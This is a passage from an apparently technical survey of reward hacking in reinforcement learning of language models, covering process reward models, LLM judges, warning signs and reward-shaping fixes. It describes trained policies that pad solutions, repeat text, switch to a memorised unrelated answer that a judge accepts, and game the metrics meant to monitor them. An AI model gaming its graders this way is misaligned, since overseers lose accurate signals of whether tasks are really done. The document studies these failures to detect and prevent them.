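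Cheng and colleagues blame the accepted solutions, because rewarding them encourages the policy to repeat itself. The timing supports this explanation, but training still collapsed when they tried to fix the problem by giving these solutions a verified reward of 0. They found that the policy had started to repeat the same ideas in different words, which their repetition measure could not detect because it compares exact text. The PRM may also have driven the repetition directly, since its scores covered every problem and its training data did not include repetition of this kind.

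### A judge that sees the reference solution

A slower collapse shows more of what happens before accuracy falls to zero. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using scores from a language-model judge as the only reward. They call the judge a PRM, but it does not score individual steps. It reads the problem, a reference solution and the policy's whole response, then gives one score according to a rubric:

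- 1 for a completely correct solution
- 0.5 for a generally correct solution with omissions or minor errors
- 0 for a solution that has fatal errors or does not address the problem.

Because each response received only one score, the policy could increase its reward only by making the whole response look better to the judge, not by splitting steps or adding more.

For the first 300 updates, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0%, close to the 46.3% peak of a separate run that used a verified outcome reward. Responses then became much longer because the judge gave verbose answers higher scores. Accuracy stopped improving and had fallen by about a third, to 29.6%, by update 600, although Tan and colleagues describe this phase as stagnation. Over the next 100 updates, accuracy fell to 2.4% while the reward approached its maximum of 1.0. Response length reached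 about 6,500 tokens.

The judge was fairly reliable on text from the untrained model. Three people graded 500 of that model's responses using the judge's rubric, and the judge agreed with their majority 91.2% of the time. The reported figures imply about 85% agreement on the 168 responses with wrong final answers. These checks covered ordinary mistakes, but training produced text that the untrained model would rarely write.

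Tan and colleagues sampled solutions at update 1,000 to see what the policy had learned. One problem was to find every positive integer n for which n² + 1 divides n! + 1, and the only answer is 1. All three solutions began correctly and checked small cases. After 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, each switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and gave its answer, 2. The policy had apparently memorised an easy solution that the judge scored highly, and used it when it got stuck.

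The same policy answered an easier number theory problem correctly in all three samples, but its solutions averaged 1,522 tokens, compared with 519 for the policy trained on checked answers. The exploit therefore appeared mainly on problems that the policy could not solve. Access to a reference solution did not prevent the exploit, even though the rubric required the judge to give a score of 0 to a response that did not address the problem.

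### How one accepted mistake spreads

Tan and colleagues suggest that the collapse came from a feedback loop within GRPO's groups. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a hard problem. The judge gives 0 to seven of them and 0.5 to a long, wrong one. The group's mean is 0.0625 and its standard deviation is about 0.165, so the long solution has an advantage of

(0.5 − 0.0625) / 0.165 ≈ +2.65

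The other seven each get −0.38. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the half mark has the same effect as a full mark. The update makes similar long solutions more likely, so the next batch contains more of them and the judge has more chances to accept one.

On an easier problem, where for example six other solutions score 1 and one scores 0, the same score gives the long solution an advantage of about −0.90. The loop is therefore strongest on hard problems, where there are few correct solutions to outscore the long one. The run fits this explanation, since length increased before accuracy collapsed and before the reward reached its maximum. But the run did not isolate the loop from other possible causes.

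Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the idea more directly with language-model judges that compare a response with a known answer. They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter policy so that it occasionally wrote empty responses of 14 kinds, such as a single opening brace. Before reinforcement learning, they measured how often the policy produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates to predict which exploit would spread first. With 256 responses per update, the expected number of rewarded exploits is

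256 × (share of responses using the exploit) × (share the judge accepts)

If 2% of responses use an exploit and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, about three exploits earn a reward in each update.

An exploit took hold in 12 of the 21 runs that used hard problems and seeded exploits, but in none of the runs on easy problems. The first exploit to take hold in a run was always the one with the highest predicted number of rewards. Exploits typically received a few hundred rewards before they spread, with a range of 234 to 804.

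These judges were not PRMs, but the result suggests why PURE's failures came at such different times. Planning steps are common in ordinary solutions and score highly, so summed rewards can reinforce them from the first batch. A policy rarely gives only "Thank you." as its answer to a mathematics problem, so it would take longer for rewards to make that response common.

### Solving another problem at the end

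When Rahman and colleagues trained policies without format rules, the policies added an unrelated problem they could solve. How quickly this failure appeared depended on which of three judges was used, all built from the same model. One gave only a verdict on the whole solution, another marked each step before giving its verdict, and the third also explained its marks. For all three, only the final verdict counted towards the reward.

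The training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates with the two judges that marked steps. With the outcome-only judge, it rose smoothly until about update 400, when that run collapsed too. Rahman and colleagues do not explain the difference. A judge that works through the text step by step may be more likely to give a favourable verdict because it has just marked the easy steps of the added problem. Ordinary variation between runs could also account for some of the gap.

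Training with the outcome-only judge failed more slowly, but it produced the least accurate of the three policies once format rules blocked the added problems. That policy averaged 33.5% on MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems, compared with 34.0% for the policy trained with the judge that marked steps and 41.1% for the one whose judge also explained its marks.

Tan and colleagues' judge saw a reference solution and these judges did not, but both kinds accepted text about the wrong problem. The format rules worked here because the policy gave an answer to the assigned problem before adding another. They might not catch the vector exercise in PAPO, because a response that changes subject before answering may contain just one boxed answer.

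### An agent with rising scores and falling success

Process scores can also be misleading when training agents, which take actions instead of writing a proof or calculation. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. In a typical task, the agent heats a mug and puts it in a cabinet, using commands such as "go to shelf 1". The PRM estimated how likely each action was to lead to success. It learned from about 10,000 games played by an earlier version of the agent.

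After the first 400 updates, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70%, while its process reward on validation data kept rising. Step inflation is an unlikely cause, because taking more actions brought no extra reward. Training compared two possible responses and reinforced the one with the higher PRM score, without adding up scores over the game. More likely, the agent had found actions that the PRM overrated because they were rare in the PRM's training data.

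Choudhury tried to detect the problem by training several reward models on different parts of the data. Diverging scores could have shown that the agent was doing something unfamiliar, but all the scores kept rising. Models trained on data from the same agent may overrate the same unfamiliar actions, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the actions are good.

Retraining the PRM on games from the improved agent before training continued helped. Over three rounds, the success rate on unseen games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then to 85.8%, and finally to 88.1%.

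### Which warning signs moved first

The table compares how much notice each sign gave before the main fall in accuracy.

| Run | Warning sign | When it appeared | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPO, judge score only | Length rose quickly | Update 300 | About 300 updates before the final crash |
| PURE, doubled PRM scores | Truncation and repetition appeared in accepted solutions | Update 361 | 4 updates |
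| ScalePRM, no format rules | Reward reached 1.0 with the step-marking judges | Updates 50 to 100 | Not reported in updates |
| PURE, summed scores | All logged measures changed together | Updates 25 to 30 | None |
| PURE, minimum-based scores | Correct answers fell as the process score rose | Update 270 | None |
| Choudhury's agent | None, as the process reward kept rising | – | None |

These counts are only roughly comparable, because each update used 512 solutions in PURE and 1,024 in PAPO. But length was clearly the sign with the longest warning. Stopping the PAPO run soon after update 300 would have kept a policy close to its best accuracy.

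Longer responses can also be a sign of progress. When Tan and colleagues combined the judge's score with a checked answer, responses grew to about 4,600 tokens while accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to about 52%. Growing length is therefore a reason to check accuracy, but stopping every run when responses get longer would lose some of the best policies. Growth can still cause harm by itself. When Tan and colleagues rewarded length directly alongside the checked answer in a control run, accuracy ended at 1.7%.

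Step count has a similar limitation. A rise in the count would have alerted a developer to the padding in Rahman and colleagues' runs, but extra steps can also be useful. A sharp drop is a warning too, because the count falls to one when a policy puts its whole solution in one step. But counting step tags can miss an added problem if it is outside the tags, as it was in Rahman and colleagues' example.

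Repetition is easier to interpret, because useful reasoning rarely needs the same passage many times. It also appears outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques, with a process reward for matching human critiques. Late in training, its responses became very long and repeated the same critique, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward declined. To address this, the developers instructed the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

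Repetition measures become less reliable once they affect the reward. PURE's policy stopped triggering the exact-text measure after Cheng and colleagues used it to withhold rewards, but its solutions were still repetitive. Monitoring at least one measure without including it in the reward is useful because the policy has no direct incentive to avoid triggering it.

A maximum reward is a clear reason to stop the run and inspect the output, especially on problems the policy could not solve before. But the reward may reach its maximum too late, as it did in PAPO, or never reach it, since a PRM can keep scoring worse solutions above better ones without giving any of them a perfect score.

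### Why developers still need held-out accuracy

None of these signs reveals every failure, so developers also need to test the policy on problems held out of training. Choudhury left open how to detect the agent's decline without measuring its success rate, which is hard to measure at scale. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that exploits are hard to detect from training responses alone when they involve meaning, such as flattery, rather than an obvious format. Some failures also last a long time: in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training failures, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 updates while accuracy fell.

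An outside benchmark can show when training starts to make a policy worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical questions with a weak judge and a strong one. The weak judge agreed with a panel of reference judges on 76–82% of responses, and the strong judge on 92%. With the weak judge, the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. With the strong judge, the score kept improving through the final checkpoint. PAPO's judge agreed with people at a similar rate, 91.2%, but its policy still collapsed after update 600. High agreement on an initial sample therefore can't replace tests during training.

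A developer who knows the answers to the training problems can check the process scores against them during the run. *Logs of PURE* includes a measure called "match", which counts how often the two agree. A solution matches if its combined process score is positive and its answer is correct, or if the score is zero or negative and the answer is wrong. The developer can record this measure without using the known answers in the reward.

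Accuracy on training problems doesn't show how well the policy handles new ones. Of PURE's three main runs, the one with only a verified outcome reward had the highest training accuracy but the lowest benchmark average. It averaged 48.3%, compared with 49.3% for the run with only PRM scores and 53.3% for the run that combined both.

The test set also has to be large enough to tell a real decline from chance. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points with 36 problems and 1.8 points with 500. Verma reports an evaluation whose ranking changed when the number of samples rose from 36 to 500. A small test would eventually detect PAPO's crash, but it could easily miss a loss of a few points at the start.

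Frequent tests limit how much training a developer loses. Tan and colleagues tested every 10 updates, which was often enough to follow PAPO's decline. PURE collapsed only four updates after the first warning, so tests every 10 updates could have missed that warning. Saved checkpoints let a developer go back to a better policy after such a failure. Reading some accepted solutions can also help, because PURE's answer checker was still marking repetitive solutions correct when the collapse began.

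## Can the reward be rewritten so that useless steps earn nothing?

Monitoring limits how much training a developer loses to reward hacking, but it leaves the incentive in place. Developers can also change the reward so that a useless step earns nothing. Several methods attempt this, most of them drawing on a 1999 theorem about adding rewards to a task.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal. A policy that repeats easy steps exploits its reward in much the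 same way.

Adding rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each move from s to s′ the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The designer can choose any Φ. The paper also shows that, without further assumptions about the task, any other form of added reward can make a worse policy look best.

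Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, then moving forward and back earns 2 − 1 = +1, and the agent can repeat this forever. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal, moving back loses the 3 again. The round trip then totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

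The reason is that neighbouring terms cancel. Without discounting, the added rewards along a path sum to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = Φ(end) − Φ(s₀)

The theorem sets the potential at the end to zero, so every path gets the same extra total, −Φ(s₀), and none gains on another.

For a language model, the state is the question plus the steps so far, and a natural potential is the chance of reaching the right answer from that state. The added reward for a step is then the change in that chance, which is 0 for the restated equation in the fraction problem.

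The condition on the end of the path matters. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of shaping to GRPO, using a learned score of the text so far as the potential. The question has a potential of zero, so the shaping adds up to the score of the finished response. This total can't grow with the number of steps, but it differs between responses. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly notes that one-time bonuses don't accumulate but can still change which path is best.

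### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues' two fixes for step inflation both keep the checked answer in the reward and limit what the PRM can add. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and cuts off anything above zero:

Clip reward = min(score − η, 0)

Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets nothing, because the checked answer already judges it. In a solution with K steps, the total is

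(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_{K−2} − r_{K−1}) + r_{K−1} = r₁

The table applies both methods to the made-up solutions used earlier to compare aggregation rules. Solution A is wrong. Its steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and each filler step scores 0.95. Solution B is right and has four steps that score 0.9 each. Solution C is one vacuous sentence that scores 0.98. The threshold is 0.85.

| Step reward | A (wrong) | A + 10 fillers | B (right) | C (vacuous) |
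|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3.6 | 13.1 | 3.6 | 0.98 |
| Clip | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Padding no longer raises A's total under any of the fixes. Under Clip, low-scoring nonsense even lowers the total. "Step ready.", for example, scores 0.12 and loses 0.73 each time it appears. But no step can raise the total either, so the PRM alone would never rank B above C. Only the checked answer, which adds 5 points in these experiments, separates them.

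Delta still rewards a safe opening. If B began with C's sentence, its total would rise from 0.9 to 0.98. This gain is small compared with the 5 points for a right answer, but it may be the only reward available on a problem the policy can't solve.

The total also leaves out part of the incentive. By the same cancellation, the return from any step before the last is that step's own score plus the reward for a right answer. Gao and colleagues present this as an advantage, because later steps no longer affect a step's process reward. But a filler step scored 0.95 also gets slightly more credit than a genuine step scored 0.9 in the same position. Applying Clip first removes this difference, because both scores are above the threshold η and become 0. The PRM then penalises only steps that score below η, and each penalty applies to that step alone.

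With these fixes, training of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct remained stable for five epochs, whereas it had collapsed within one epoch under the unmodified PRM reward. Accuracy on MATH was as follows.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answer | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Checked answer + Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Checked answer + Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Checked answer + Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

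The best greedy result is 0.9 percentage points above that from rewarding the checked answer alone, or 43 more problems out of 5,000. Ordinary variation between training runs could produce a gap of that size. On five other Qwen models, adding Clip and Delta changed greedy accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.7 points. Sampled accuracy improved more consistently, rising by 0.4 to 1.8 points on all five. The fixes clearly made the PRM much safer to train on, but there is weaker evidence that the PRM then improved the policy much.

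### Rewarding only the worst step

PURE keeps the PRM as the main reward and changes how a solution's score depends on its steps. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w gets that score as its return, and every later step gets 0. To fit this into standard training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight and then add up the results as usual:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

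This weighting is a softmax over the negative scores, and T is a temperature that controls how sharply it favours low ones. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(−r_w/T) gives the weight on step i as

exp(−(rᵢ − r_w)/T) / Σⱼ exp(−(rⱼ − r_w)/T)

For the worst step, the numerator is exp(0) = 1. If only one step has the lowest score, rᵢ − r_w is positive for every other step, so the other numerators shrink to 0 as T approaches 0. The worst step's weight therefore approaches 1, and the other weights approach 0. In the limit, the sum starting at step w or any earlier step is r_w, and the sum starting at any later step is 0, which is the intended rule.

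Cheng and colleagues train with T = 0.1, so the match is close but not exact. Ten fillers raise A's total only from 0.204 to 0.208. B gains more, from 0.90 to 0.93. Its steps score close to the fillers, so the weights spread across all the steps. B's total stays below 0.95, the score of a single filler, however much padding the policy adds.

The temperature also affects which steps get the blame. Cheng and colleagues illustrate their method on the problem about rotating a complex number, with T = 1. The next table adds the returns for the same scores at the training temperature and in the limit. Steps 1 to 3 are planning, and the first mistake is in step 5.

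| Step | PRM score | Return, T = 1 | Return, T = 0.1 | Return, T → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | −0.14 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.19 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.27 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −0.32 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.21 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0 |

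At T = 1, the first wrong step gets the most blame. At T = 0.1, the planning steps get as much blame as the mistake, and the two wrong steps at the end get almost none. The training signal is therefore less precise than the illustration suggests, though it still avoids rewarding the policy for planning without solving.

The rule limits a solution's total reward, but the policy that scores highest under the PRM may still fail to solve problems, as the "Thank you." answers showed.

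### Rewarding a better chance of success

Another approach rewards each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching a right answer. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) calls this change progress. Its main question is which policy's chance to measure.

Setlur and colleagues judge each step by how it changes the chance that a separate model, which they call the prover, reaches the correct answer. Using the policy's own chance would add nothing, because standard training already credits a step for how much it improves the policy's expected result. The update would be equivalent to using the checked answer alone. The prover also needs suitable strength, because a very strong model can recover from any step, even one that merely restates the question, and a very weak model fails whatever the step.

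One way to build a prover is to give the policy K attempts and keep a correct answer if there is one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If a good step raises p from 0.10 to 0.20, the prover's success probability rises from 1 − 0.9^K to 1 − 0.8^K.

| Attempts (K) | Prover's chance before | Prover's chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
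| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | +0.25 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 1.000 | +0.001 |

The good step stands out more with 4 attempts than it does for the policy itself, but with 64 attempts it no longer stands out. In the experiments, provers with K above 1 but not too large worked better, and some provers weaker than the policy also helped.

Setlur and colleagues trained a model to predict the prover's progress and combined it with the outcome reward. The effective reward for a step is

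(policy's chance of success after the step) + α × (prover's progress)

In reinforcement learning with Gemma 2 models, this reward was 5 to 6 times as sample-efficient as an ORM, and accuracy was over 6% higher. The paper reports that earlier gains from automatically labelled PRMs were only 1–2%. The new gains are the largest reported for step rewards by any method here, but they measure accuracy and efficiency, not padding. The paper argues that a policy may need trivial or repetitive steps while it searches for an answer. This reward gives a restatement no progress credit, but doesn't penalize it either.

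The method keeps a useful step signal because it credits each step only with its own progress. If a step were also credited with the progress of all later steps, the intermediate terms would cancel, leaving the final result minus the prover's chance of success before the step. That chance is the same whichever step the policy writes next, so training would behave as if the reward for the checked answer had a larger weight.

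The 1999 theorem no longer applies when steps are credited separately. Suppose one step makes the policy certain to succeed but doesn't change the prover's chance of success, while another leaves the policy with a 0.9 chance and raises the prover's by 0.3. With α = 1, the first step earns 1.0 and the second earns 1.2, although the first is better for the policy.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that when step rewards are added up in full, progress (how much a step changes the chance of success) can serve as an optimal process reward, whichever policy it is measured under. They also show that rewarding the chance of success itself can lead to a worse policy. This supports replacing the usual sampled labels with progress labels. However, the proof assumes exact values, and a policy can still exploit errors in a learned estimate of progress.

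### Tying every step to the final answer

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the connection to the final answer into the PRM itself. Their model, called a conditional reward model (CRM), estimates h(t), the probability that step t ruins a solution that was sound until then. The probability that a solution of T steps survives to a right answer is

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

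The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), where h(t) is the step's risk. The step rewards add up to log S(T) because S(T) is the product of the 1 − h(t) terms. A step with no risk earns 0 and any other step earns less, so padding can't raise the total. Ten filler steps with a 5% risk each would lower it by about 0.51.

Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from potential-based shaping, with log S(t) as the potential. The shaping theorem guarantees that the optimal policies under the original reward stay optimal, but their main training runs have no original reward based on a checked answer. The potential also keeps its value at the end instead of returning to zero. The policy therefore maximises a learned estimate of correctness. The formula is the logarithm of the product rule, under which C scored higher than B.

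The CRM nevertheless held up well in the reported runs. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on about 57,000 problems. The table shows accuracy when the reward did not use checked answers, and the average covers six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6% | 10.0% | 36.9% |
| PURE | 76.0% | 26.6% | 42.2% |
| CRM, log(1 − h) | 77.8% | 43.3% | 48.5% |
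| CRM, 1 − h | 71.4% | 13.3% | 36.8% |
| Logarithm of the ordinary PRM's score | 71.4% | 16.6% | 35.3% |

With the ordinary PRM, the reward climbed quickly while the policy filled its answers with repeated text and accuracy fell. The CRM policy didn't do this. CRM's large lead over PURE on AIME 2024 comes from solving 13 of the 30 problems rather than 8, so the average is a better guide.

The last two rows help explain the result. Replacing log(1 − h) with 1 − h while keeping the same scoring model led to reward hacking, so a better scorer can't fully explain it. Taking the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's score also failed, so the logarithm isn't enough either. Responses became very short in both failed runs. This is surprising for 1 − h, because each extra step earns a positive reward, which would usually lead to more steps.

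An unfinished text should also score well under the CRM if no step in it ruins the solution. The policy did not learn to exploit this during the reported training, but the formula allows it.

### Cancelling the effect on the total

The strictest methods adjust the step rewards so that these rewards can't make a wrong solution score higher than a right one. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two such methods from earlier work on reinforcement learning.

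Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts the solution's own mean step score from each step:

new step reward = step score − mean score of the solution

The new step rewards always sum to zero, so only the checked answer affects a solution's total. Solutions A, B and C all get 0 from their steps, and padding A doesn't change that.

Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) changes the step rewards only when they would favour a wrong solution. Let P be the process reward that a solution collects from some point on, and P* the process reward that the best policy would collect from there, or 0 if that is negative. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the correction amounts to

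- wrong answer: replace P with the smaller of P and 1 + P* − ε
- right answer: replace P with the larger of P and P*

where ε is a small positive number. Suppose the best right solution has a process reward of 1 and a long wrong one has 6. The uncorrected totals are 2 for the right solution and 6 for the wrong one. ADOPS leaves the right solution at 2 and cuts the wrong one to just below 2.

Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on the dataset from *VersaPRM*, which contains about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions on many subjects. Each line has a label of +1 or −1. They identified the solutions with the highest total reward for each question and checked whether those solutions were right. The table shows shares of all solutions.

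| Reward | Right, highest | Right, not highest | Wrong, highest | Wrong, not highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

Of the solutions with the highest total under the original labels, about 30% were wrong, compared with 21% under Delta. Delta still seems to favour more wrong solutions than the original labels do, partly because it produces many ties for first place.

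Delta's total is the first line's label plus the reward for a right answer, so its errors also depend on the scale of the rewards. If a right answer adds 1, a right solution with a bad first line gets 1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong solution with a good first line gets 1. With the 5 points that Gao and colleagues gave a right answer, a right solution would have scored higher than a wrong one whatever their first lines. Under Delta, only 0.6% of solutions were right but did not score highest, which suggests that many of the wrong solutions it favoured had no right solution to be compared with.

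This analysis used a fixed dataset, and no policy was trained on any of the four rewards. The zeros for GRM and ADOPS confirm what the formulas already imply. The test can't show how a policy would behave under these rewards, because existing solutions contain none of the text that a policy learns to write when it optimises a PRM.

Although the solution's total reward is zero, GRM could still reinforce padding if the training code credits each step with the rewards that follow it. The padded version of A has a mean of 0.873, so each filler gets about +0.077 and the first of the ten has a return of +0.77. The fillers also shrink the penalty on A's mistake from −0.36 to −0.05.

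### What remains of the step signal

If the step rewards can't change which policy is best, they can only change how quickly training finds it. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several reinforcement learning algorithms, an agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent that doesn't receive them but starts with the potential added to its estimates of how good each action is. A PRM used this way provides an initial guess about which partial solutions are promising, and experience can correct it.

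If the potential matched the best achievable result from every state, each step's reward would immediately show whether the step had lowered that result. But common training methods gain little from this. PPO's value model already estimates the result from each state. When GRPO gives a whole solution one advantage, the benefit disappears completely. All solutions in a group start from the same question, so the shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

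Methods that still get a strong signal from individual steps do so by departing from the shaping theorem. *Rewarding Progress*, for example, credits each step separately. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards changes between stages in whether the model could answer correctly. Because its potential is only approximate and GRPO normalises the rewards across a group, the paper treats the theorem as support for the form of the reward, not as a guarantee about the whole training process.

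The theorem also gives little protection on problems that the policy never solves. Every checked answer then gets a reward of 0, and any differences in credit between steps come from the PRM alone. The best policy is still one that solves the problem, but the updates may not lead to it.

Even a perfect guarantee would leave some padding in place. If two correct solutions earn the same total, one with 4 steps and one with 40, the reward doesn't favor the shorter one. A discount can penalize the extra steps. With γ = 0.98, restating a line at a potential of 0.875 earns 0.98 × 0.875 − 0.875 = −0.0175, while a check that raises the chance of success by more than about 0.018 still earns a positive reward. *SHAPE* (2026) uses a discount that depends on length. If the reward for the checked answer isn't discounted in the same way, the potentials no longer cancel, and the developer gives up the guarantee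 in exchange for shorter solutions.

In theory, step rewards can also add only a limited amount of information beyond final results. Jia and colleagues show that an algorithm can estimate step rewards from data that records only each solution's total reward, provided the data cover the kinds of steps the new policy will take. The extra data needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps. That can still be a lot of data. Their error bound grows with the number of steps to the power 1.5, so going from 4 steps to 16 makes it 8 times as large.

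## Does tying process scores to the checked final answer stop the exploitation?

A developer who knows the final answers can use them to limit the reward from process scores. If the limit is strict, wrong solutions can't get more reward than correct ones, which removes the most damaging exploits. The policy can still pad correct solutions, and the final answers can't be used to check the PRM on problems that the policy never solves.

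Some methods add the process reward to the reward for a correct final answer. Others count process scores only when the final answer is correct, use them mainly to compare solutions with wrong answers, or keep retraining the PRM on checked answers.

### Adding the two rewards

PURE computes a separate advantage from each reward and adds them:

advantage = (checked reward − average of the other solutions) + (process return − process baseline)

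In the mixed run, Cheng and colleagues used known answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems. On the rest, the first bracket was zero and the PRM alone guided training. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC23 | Average | Without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked answers | 79.4 | 36.8 | 41.8 | 23.3 | 60.0 | 48.3 | 45.3 |
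| PRM | 81.8 | 38.2 | 44.7 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| PRM + a tenth of answers | 82.6 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 20.0 | 82.5 | 53.3 | 46.0 |

The mixed run's lead comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. It solved 33 of them, and the other two runs solved 24 each. Without AMC23, the lead shrinks to less than one percentage point. The paper's average for the PRM alone appears to be an error, because the five scores in that row average 48.3, the same as for checked answers.

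Mixing did better on the other two base models. Even with AMC23 excluded, it scored about 3.5 points higher than checked answers alone and about 2.5 points higher than the PRM alone, so mixing probably helps, but by less than the 53.3 suggests. The runs that used the PRM also reached the same MATH-500 accuracy as the checked-answer run with about 30% as many updates.

All the exploits from the earlier sections remain possible on the nine tenths of problems without a checked answer. The run with doubled PRM scores collapsed.

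Simply mixing process scores with answer rewards doesn't work well even when every answer is checked. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu and colleagues found that averaging step scores into the reward gave lower accuracy than rewarding checked answers alone. *VeriGate* tested five weights for a bonus added to every step of a correct solution. Larger weights brought no consistent gain and sometimes reduced accuracy. If the training code sums the rewards of later steps, such a bonus also rewards correct solutions for being longer.

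A more recent mixture, *BoT-GRPO* (2026), gives each token a weighted sum of a score for the whole answer and a score for the step it belongs to, with the whole-answer score dominant. In mathematics, every step after one marked incorrect scores 0, so filler can still earn step reward, but only before the mistake.

### Counting process scores only in right solutions

Used alone, Tan and colleagues' language-model judge led to a collapse. Their method, PAPO, counts the judge's scores only in solutions with a right answer and computes the advantage in three steps:

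1. Normalise the checked rewards over the whole group, as GRPO does.
2. Normalise the judge's scores among the right solutions only. Wrong solutions get 0 here, as does a right solution with no other right one to compare it with.
3. Add the two results.

Suppose a group has eight solutions, four of them right. The judge gives a score of 1 to two of the right solutions and 0.5 to the other two. It would also give 0.5 to one long, wrong solution and 0 to the other three wrong ones. The table shows each solution's advantage under four rewards.

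| Solutions | Judge's score | Judge only | Checked answer only | Multiplied | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, rigorous | 1 | +1.44 | +1 | +1.51 | +2 |
| 2 right, with gaps | 0.5 | +0.16 | +1 | +0.30 | 0 |
| 1 wrong, long | 0.5 | +0.16 | −1 | −0.90 | −1 |
| 3 wrong | 0 | −1.12 | −1 | −0.90 | −1 |

Training on the judge's score alone makes the long, wrong solution more likely. Multiplying that score by the checked reward prevents this, because every wrong solution then earns 0. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, multiplication also avoided the collapse, but the best accuracy with this method on OlympiadBench was 46.7%, compared with 46.3% for checked answers and 51.3% for PAPO.

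Tan and colleagues blame the single normalisation. The multiplied rewards in the example are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their standard deviation comes mostly from the difference between right and wrong solutions. After normalisation, the rigorous solutions are therefore only 1.21 above the right solutions with gaps. PAPO divides the difference between these two groups by the spread among right solutions alone, which raises it to 2.

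This explanation applies only to groups with both right and wrong answers. When all eight answers are right, the multiplied reward equals the judge's score, so the two methods give identical advantages.

Both methods therefore still provide a training signal when every answer is right, unlike training on checked answers alone. In the checked-answer run, the share of solutions with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, and accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from its peak at update 750 to 43.0% by update 1,090. With PAPO, the share stayed at about 44%. PAPO also outperformed training on checked answers alone in 28 of 30 comparisons across five models and six benchmarks, and a larger judge with a finer rubric raised its OlympiadBench accuracy to 54.7%.

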